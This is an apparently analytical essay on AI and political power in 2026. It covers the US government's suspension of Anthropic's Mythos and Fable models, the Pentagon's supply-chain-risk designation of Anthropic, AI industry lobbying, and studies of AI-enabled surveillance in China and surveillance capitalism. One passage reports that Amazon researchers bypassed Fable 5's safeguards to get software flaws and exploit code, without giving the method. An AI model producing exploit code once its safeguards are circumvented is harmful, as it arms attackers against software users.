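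The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to its Mythos model, although the company had at first appeared to control access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Anthropic also told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission, according to a CNBC report relayed in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*.

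According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order also covered Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, and Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the EU now had to negotiate with the government that could switch the model off, not with the company that made it.

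Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the law was written for goods, software and information that cross a border, while the model stays on machines in the United States. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes treating access to a model as an export as novel. If American courts rejected this interpretation, the government would need another law to block access this way again.

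The reasons for the order are also disputed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the letter is not public. Officials acted after another company reported a way around the model's restrictions, which Anthropic considers a narrow problem. A single source says officials also feared that a group linked to China had used Mythos, but Anthropic says officials never raised this.

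Accounts differ on what the EU lost. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Mythos at the start of June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the order cut ENISA off, while Cisco and some other early testers kept the preview version. But Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), also relaying Bloomberg, describes only an offer in late May, followed by months of talks. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only.

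Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 at the time either. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an unnamed official gives the reason that "they're American companies" and says the policy applied to every new frontier model. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from its director to Parliament quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

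The White House reversed its ban in October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also warned that a country relying on foreign technology can't assume such an arrangement will last.

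The EU and Britain made no concessions, because Washington publicly demanded none. It wanted American agencies and companies to have the models first. The Europeans lobbied and waited, and recovered much of their access because the White House relented. This is still domination in the republican sense, since they had no control over the decision. In Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, says Washington was wrong to withhold Mythos from its closest intelligence partners. An American election might produce a friendlier policy, but Australians and Britons can't vote in it.

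In May, OpenAI offered European banks its GPT-5.5 model, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement for Mythos. This weakened Anthropic's leverage for a while, since the banks could test their systems without Mythos. But OpenAI is also an American company, so its offer did not protect the banks from the US government.

The Mythos case also involved the panopticon effect. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* lists among the unsettled points in the talks how much Anthropic could see of European systems while they used the model. In June, Anthropic began requiring that all data from the use of Mythos and Fable be stored for 30 days, saying it needed this to detect cyberattacks. Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* reports that after complaints, the company let business customers keep the data in their own cloud and hold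 the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data there every 15 minutes, but the company receives only a signal of a possible threat and can't read the requests. This limits what Anthropic can see, but the company can still cut off a customer's access.

### Whether pressure destroys its own source

The usual argument that such leverage can't last is that each time a state or company uses a chokepoint, others have a stronger reason to replace it. Some evidence supports this. The Criminal Court is changing its software, and China is making its own chips. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes politicians around the world calling for AI under their own control after the June order. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, calls the order "a massive wake-up call" in The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access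 after sweeping U.S. order*. Cohere is Canadian and would gain customers if governments looked for suppliers outside the United States.

Akimitsu's work on minerals best supports this argument. Deposits are much less concentrated than refineries. For example, China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite. Gallium doesn't need its own mines because refiners can recover it while processing aluminium ore. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium in it. After China introduced export controls in 2023, companies announced recovery projects in six countries, including Australia, Canada and Greece. China's position therefore comes from factories that others could also build.

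But a dominant supplier can defend its position with low prices. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all once produced gallium and stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Any new producer risks being undercut in the same way, so Akimitsu thinks governments may have to guarantee purchases or a minimum price. A new mine also takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and in the invented example, a wait of only three years was enough to make the threat work.

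Replacing one product may also leave a state dependent on the same underlying suppliers. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. If a European government paid for its own model and ran it on Nvidia chips in a European data centre, Washington could no longer switch the model off, but it could stop the sale of new chips. The existing chips would keep working for several years, which would give the European government some time. According to DW, Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic research institute ifo, says that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and should build data centres, chip factories and power supplies.

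The United States can also depend on the states that use its AI. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat warns that the American government will control the "on-off switch" if economies everywhere come to run on American models. He mentions a scenario by European researchers and investors in which the EU ends up as a vassal of the United States or China. He allows that this may be too alarmist, because freely available models may stay competitive and Europe has other technologies that the world needs. ASML's machines are the obvious example, since no American company can make the most advanced chips without them. But a European threat to withhold them would be hard to believe, because the machines contain important American parts and Europe would also lose the chips.

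The size of the demand also matters. Suppose the country in the invented example could build its own cloud service for $20 billion. It might do so after one demand that cost it $12 billion, if it expected another, but probably not to avoid a demand that cost it $200 million, such as buying a few American aircraft or dropping an inquiry. A government that made only small demands and never had to carry out its threat could therefore keep its leverage for a long time.

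## Governments against their own AI companies

The United States can use AI models as leverage over other countries only if American companies do what their government tells them. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models without restrictions, and it sued when the government punished it. But when the Commerce Department ordered it in June to keep foreigners from using its newest models, it switched the models off the same day, although it thought the order was a mistake.

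### What each side holds

A government can ban a product, fine a company and imprison its managers. It is also a large customer and can tell its other suppliers whom they may do business with. An AI company has a model that officials can't build themselves and staff who could leave, and it knows better than anyone else what the model can do. The US government has its own testers, but in June it acted on a report by researchers at Amazon.

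Most of the government's powers let it stop AI companies from doing things. It can shut down a model within hours, but it can't order engineers to make the next one better. In February 2026 officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies fill its orders first. The Act might have forced Anthropic to hand over an existing model, but the engineers needed to adapt it for the military could still have resigned.

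Competition between developers strengthens the government. Within hours of President Trump's ban on Anthropic's products, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon therefore had another supplier, unlike the tax office, which had only one. Even so, replacing a model takes time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed.

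### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except two. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill their targets without a human decision.

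NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military should make operational decisions and said the two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described wider restrictions, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. His account doesn't match the petition, though he may have been describing earlier terms.

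Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, put the Pentagon's case in a post quoted by MeriTalk, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". It is hard to disagree that an elected government should decide how its army fights, and Anthropic didn't claim a right to command soldiers. It set conditions on what it would sell, as suppliers often do. The difficulty is that an AI model such as Claude can enforce its maker's conditions after the sale by refusing requests, whereas a tank manufacturer that disapproves of a war can't stop its tanks from firing.

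According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government had normally reserved this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

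The Pentagon used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 of Title 41 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
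| Early ruling | March 2026: blocked the government's measures for the time being | April 2026: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 2026: unlawful | September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In its records, the Pentagon cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for designating it a supply chain risk, Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports. In her August order, Lin called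 the evidence for the government's measures "slim". Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and to a hearing before being penalised.

The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with those conclusions but upheld the other designation. In ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas grants that Anthropic may have noble intentions but says the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version after delivery,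 but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

Katsas is describing the power that the tax office's supplier had over it, and the Pentagon is right to want protection from that power. But every company that trains and updates a model has it, even if the company has never objected to anything. Anthropic told the Pentagon what Claude would refuse to do, which is easier to plan around than a secret change. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, similarly argued that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly doesn't pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

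The surviving designation is narrower than the original ban. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still buy it. In September, Anthropic added its Fable 5.1 model to its government platform (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling could extend a law against hostile foreigners to every government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Congress might also limit such designations. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions wording in a defence bill that would stop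 the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

Neither side has got its way. The Pentagon still doesn't have a Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Investors still backed the company, which joined the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next morning Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

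In China, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from going public in what would have been the largest share sale up to then. Ma largely disappeared from public life for months. No court ruled that the regulators had retaliated. The US and Chinese governments both punished a critic, but Anthropic could sue, publish its complaints and still sell its shares.

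### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic obeyed the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though the Commerce Department's authority to issue it was doubtful. The company had released both models on 9 June, three days before the order. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that block risky requests, which made it suitable for the public.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) also identifies Amazon as the "trusted partner" that found the problem. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and rents computing power to it. Its role in finding the problem doesn't mean that it wanted a ban, which also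 took Fable away from Amazon's own cloud customers.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that foreign military intelligence services might obtain Anthropic's models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) names China and Russia among the countries that worried officials. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

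Anthropic replied that the danger was not specific to Fable, because its tests showed that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But these were the company's own tests of its own product, and officials may have feared that the same trick would also work for more dangerous requests.

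Americans lost access as well as foreigners, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Customers could still use its older models, and many sessions switched automatically to Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned of interruptions at companies that had built Fable into their own software. Narayan, the British AI minister, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have depended on them yet. A suspension would do much more harm to a hospital that had used a model for two years.

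The Commerce Department had stated in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked this power. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had acted on and whether he had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

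A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic negotiated. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to a letter described by Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic also said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for their research.

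This was *Herrschaft* in Weber's sense, since Anthropic obeyed the command because it was a command, while saying publicly that it was wrong. The government's power was also close to arbitrary. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list of permitted organisations "at any time". A court might eventually have overturned the order, but the episode lasted only 19 days.

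At the government's request, and without a formal order, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners that the administration had approved, though it said this shouldn't become "the long-term default". Investors saw a drawback to government intervention, warning during the suspension that it gave Chinese developers of open-weight models time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

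### Election money and a voluntary accord

AI companies and investors also try to influence who regulates them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. By the end of that year it had raised $125 million for the 2026 congressional elections. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want more AI regulation.

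Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, as its first target. As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act became law in December 2025 in a weaker form than the legislature had passed, probably in part because the industry had lobbied against the original. Other legislators who see what happened to Bores may also drop bills before anyone spends money against them, and that influence would not appear in campaign finance records.

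But the companies would hardly spend so much on politics if the government couldn't hurt them. Their donations, like the East India Company's payments to members of Parliament, show that they need politicians' goodwill. They also want different policies, since Anthropic is funding support for the regulation that Leading the Future opposes.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, and it leaves auditing largely to the companies. An auditor who depends on a company for fees and information has reasons to soften criticism of it, though a bad report could still embarrass the company in front of investors.

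In October, Trump appointed Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment gives the companies a powerful official to deal with, but doesn't make their promises legally binding. Signing didn't protect Anthropic from the Pentagon, since the government kept defending the designation in court.

The accord could be a sign that the companies are strong enough to avoid binding rules, although at least one had said it wanted them. Amodei had asked for regulation of all frontier developers, and Trump had rejected it. Weak rules can also suit a president, because without a law defining what he may demand from a company, he can praise it in September and suspend its product the following June.

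### Replacing the state, obeying it or joining it

Some writers think technology companies are taking over from states or markets. In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms have become like feudal lords. They no longer need to compete in markets because they own the places where others trade and can charge rent for entry. In his account, sellers on Amazon are vassals, and users are serfs who supply data without pay. The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space that governments can't easily take back.

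Varoufakis's argument is mainly about how companies make money. The critic Evgeny Morozov objected in 2022 that these companies still behave like capitalists, and the hundreds of billions they now invest each year in competing with one another support his objection. Feudal lords also had their own courts and soldiers, which AI companies lack, and even those lords could lose their land to a strong king.

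If companies were replacing states, a large AI company should be able to refuse a government order and carry on as before. The Pentagon dispute partly fits this, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions, the military went on using Claude in a war, and investors paid a record sum for the company's shares. The Fable 5 suspension doesn't fit, because a letter from one official was enough to withdraw a new product from customers worldwide.

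Stephen Walt, who studies international relations, answered Bremmer in 2021 that states would remain the dominant actors. On this view, companies have only as much freedom as governments allow them, so they would probably give in quickly once a government acts and resist mainly through that government's courts. This describes both the Fable 5 suspension and Ant Group's cancelled share sale well.

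It describes the Pentagon dispute less well, because the government used severe penalties and still didn't get what it had asked for. This was partly because parts of the government disagreed. A judge struck down one of Hegseth's measures, other agencies could keep buying Claude, and members of Congress from both parties questioned Lutnick. The demands also differed, since Lutnick wanted Anthropic to stop doing something, while Hegseth wanted it to supply something it didn't want to make.

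In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer himself moved towards a third view, that the power of technology companies and the power of the state are fusing in the United States. If he is right, public conflicts should become rarer, and companies should share information, staff and computing power with the government in return for access and lenient rules. Anthropic's promises in June, OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6, the donations to Trump's supporters and the September accord all fit this view. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result for Anthropic a "fragile truce", which suggests something less than a merger, as does the fact that the company and the government were still fighting in court five months later.

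The evidence from 2026 shows most clearly that the American government can stop its AI companies. It is much less able to make them build what it wants, and it does this best when a rival company is willing to do the work instead. The government's power over these companies would shrink if one developer got so far ahead that no rival could replace it.

If Anthropic and the Pentagon joined forces, everyone else would be worse off than if either side won. While they are in conflict, Anthropic has a reason to tell the public what the Pentagon asked for, and the Pentagon has a reason to look for hidden changes in Claude. If both wanted a surveillance programme, fewer of the people who knew about it would oppose it, and Anthropic, as a willing supplier, would have no reason to challenge it in court.

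## Data as power over populations

Surveillance gives a government power over its citizens only if it can use what it learns to identify them, predict what they will do, and then change what they do. A bus company that records every journey knows where its passengers live, work and spend their evenings, but it can do little more than charge them the fare. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides an autocrat's uses of AI into tracking individuals, forecasting their behaviour and shaping it with targeted rewards and punishments.

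### Identifying people and predicting what they will do

AI makes the biggest difference to identification. No police officer can remember more than a few thousand faces, but in 2018 a police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. AI can also interpret messages. Older systems searched them for forbidden words, which people avoided by using puns and code words, but a language model can often detect the intended meaning from context.

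People can still make identification harder. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and paid cash for train tickets to avoid leaving a record, and the government banned masks that October. Identification may also come too late to prevent a protest. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns in view of cameras, many of them holding blank sheets of paper. Police traced some of them afterwards, reportedly through their phones. But the government dropped most of its restrictions within two weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much the protests influenced that decision.

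Prediction is harder because the people a government most wants to find are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents will organise a protest next year. A very good system flags 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 900 organisers and almost 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on it would be an organiser. More data could improve these rates, but a system that wrongly flagged only one person in a thousand would still list about 10,000 people who would not organise a protest.

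A government that doesn't mind harassing the innocent can use such a list anyway. It needs officers to visit everyone on the list, and some of those people may turn against the government as a result, as bystanders did in the guerrilla wars that Lyall and Wilson studied. Occasions for protest are easier to predict than who will protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, cites work by Rory Truex showing that the Chinese authorities anticipate events that protesters could gather around, and crack down before they happen.

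Once a government has a person's name, it can change their behaviour by blocking, threatening, rewarding or persuading them. It can block someone without understanding them. Xu learned from a local official in Sichuan that when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

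Beraja and colleagues tested whether this kind of technology reduces protest. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 cases of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government purchase contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with makers of facial-recognition software.

Prefectures, the administrative units below provinces, bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest. Places with the most facial recognition would therefore also tend to have the most unrest, so a simple comparison would be misleading because the technology might appear to cause protests.

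Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. Weather affects whether people protest, since few want to stand outside in a thunderstorm, and the police cannot control it. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, the ones that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They could then test whether good weather for protests led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology than in others.

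Unrest rose less with favourable weather where past purchases were higher. When the weather was one standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) more favourable to unrest, unrest was 0.92 standard deviations higher in places with average past purchases. Where purchases were one standard deviation above average, the increase was only 0.69, about a quarter less. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect of the weather by an estimated half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, which suggests that footage is of little use to the police unless software can search it.

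Although the weather is random, purchases of facial recognition were not, so prefectures with more of it might have differed in other ways that kept people at home. Beraja and colleagues tested several such differences. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. Controlling for police hiring hardly changed the result. It is statistically rather weak in the simplest version of the analysis but firmer with controls for local income, population and government revenue.

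Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't explain how the technology had its effect. The police may have arrested organisers early, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. News reports also can't show whether those who stayed at home were any happier with the government. The researchers warn against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

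They also found that the purchases strengthened the industry. Within two years of its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that such contracts give companies access to police data, which they can use to train better software. If so, a government that watches its people closely may get better surveillance tools even if it has no plan to build up an AI industry.

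### When a government knows whom to arrest

Protest can also fall because a government gives people what they want. Xu's theory is that surveillance makes this less likely. Dictators can placate discontented people with services that everyone receives, or they can arrest the few who would lead a protest. Those few are hard to identify because people who fear arrest hide their opinions. Surveillance helps the police find them, which makes it easier for a dictator to rely on arrests instead of services.

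Suppose 10,000 people in a county dislike the government, but only 100 of them would ever organise a protest. A free clinic costing $5 million would keep most of the others from joining, leaving the organisers unable to draw a large crowd. Jailing one person costs $20,000. If the police can only narrow the organisers down to 1,000 suspects, jailing them all costs $20 million, so the county builds the clinic. If surveillance identifies the 100, jailing them costs only $2 million, so the county does that instead, and thousands of people who would never have organised a protest go without a clinic.

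Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that links population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Xu compared how local budgets changed in the about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 and the some 280 that finished later. For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 to compare about 660 pilot counties with other counties.

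Both comparisons support the theory. Counties with the new systems spent more on police and courts, arrested more activists, and provided less welfare and fewer other public services. Xu concludes that people in dictatorships are worse off when their governments are better informed.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. Counties where unrest was growing might have installed the system sooner and made more arrests anyway. Xu found that past political arrests didn't predict which counties became pilots, and accounted for earlier repression in a separate analysis. The measures are also rough, because police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime and human rights groups don't hear about every prisoner. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, a later article on digital dictatorship, argues that research on the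 subject, including Xu's, lacks a theory connecting the tools regimes use to the aims they pursue, which makes it hard to know whether findings from China would hold elsewhere.

In Xu's account, a government that can't tell its enemies from everyone else has to treat everyone fairly well. This resembles Spinoza's view that fear of a united people makes rulers govern in the public interest, but Xu's argument doesn't require the people ever to unite.

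### What surveillance doesn't tell a ruler

Xu also notes that surveillance could leave a government knowing less than before. If people see the police arresting those who complain, they will hide their views more carefully. Xu thinks governments can limit this by keeping most arrests quiet.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may give autocrats more confidence in false beliefs. For example, an autocracy's ministry might train a model to detect discontent from online complaints. In one province, complaints are rare because the police have been arresting people who complain, so the model rates the province as content. Officials then praise its governor and copy his methods elsewhere, complaints fall in those places too, and the next version of the model is trained on the new data. In a democracy, newspapers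 and elections would probably expose the mistake eventually, but here the officials who could correct it are afraid to, and the model's results seem to confirm that nothing is wrong.

East Germany shows how badly a well-informed police force can misjudge a population. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. In a report that June, the Stasi estimated the active opposition at around 2,500 people. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew the dissidents well, but most of the marchers had kept their opinions to themselves or had only recently decided that protesting was worth the risk.

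The Stasi worked largely with paper files. Modern systems can draw on records of what people do as well as what they say. People can lie about their opinions more easily than they can change whom they phone, where they go and what they search for. A model might detect that thousands of people had started reading foreign news before any of them had spoken to a neighbour about it. But it would need past examples to interpret such a change, and a country that hasn't had an uprising for thirty years has few.

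Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument is strongest when applied to governing. A ruler who needs to know whether farmers are hungry or a policy has failed is worse off if nobody dares to tell him. But to break up a protest, he mainly needs to know who is meeting whom. Beraja and colleagues' results concern protest, so both arguments could be right about the same government, which could be very good at stopping its people from organising without knowing what they want. Its mistakes would not necessarily weaken it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace warn that a deluded autocrat may be more dangerous to other countries than a well-informed one.

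### Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism

Companies have no police, but they collect much of the data that governments would like to have. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues that this gives them a new kind of power. In the early 2000s, Google discovered that records of people's searches could help predict which advertisements they would click on, as well as improve its search engine. Google, and later Facebook, collected far more data than their services needed and sold advertisers the chance to act on the predictions.

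Zuboff thinks competition drives companies from watching people to steering them, because a prediction is most reliable if the company can help make it come true. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game from 2016 whose maker let businesses pay to attract players to their premises. She calls this power to steer people "instrumentarian". Unlike a totalitarian government, a company with this power doesn't care what people believe, as long as they behave in ways that its customers pay for.

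Evgeny Morozov objected in 2019 that Zuboff mistakes ordinary capitalism for something new, because companies have always sought profit and control wherever they could. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), Cory Doctorow argues that she believes the companies' sales pitch to advertisers, that they can influence anyone, and that their power comes mostly from having so few competitors.

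The evidence partly supports Doctorow. When eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly all the people who would have clicked on them reached the site through the unpaid results. The advertisements had mostly reached people who were already going to visit. But a small influence on a large population can matter. On the day of the American congressional elections in 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that this led to 340,000 additional votes. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that a company could show such a reminder only to one party's supporters. Its power would come from knowing who supported which party, since the message itself would be harmless. People who weren't shown the reminder wouldn't know they had been left out.

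Republicans in Pettit's sense can object to this even if no company ever does it. *The new (invisible) faces of power*, an Il Sole 24 Ore column applying Pettit's ideas, describes an imbalance in which people must keep justifying their performance to employers and platforms that score and rank them by secret criteria.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias trace the same power further back, to colonialism. They argue that companies treat human life as a free raw material, much as European empires treated land. They compare a website's terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. Their argument covers Chinese as well as American companies, and they think people in rich countries are colonised too.

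Critics reply that colonialism meant massacre and slavery, and that comparing it to the use of a social network makes light of it. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing what colonialism did, which was to take resources on a vast scale, rather than how violently it did so. The comparison is also inexact because a farmer who lost his land could no longer grow food on it, whereas someone whose data a company copies still has whatever the data describe. It explains well how companies grow rich from other people's lives, but less well how they get power over those people, which depends on what a company can do to someone with the data.

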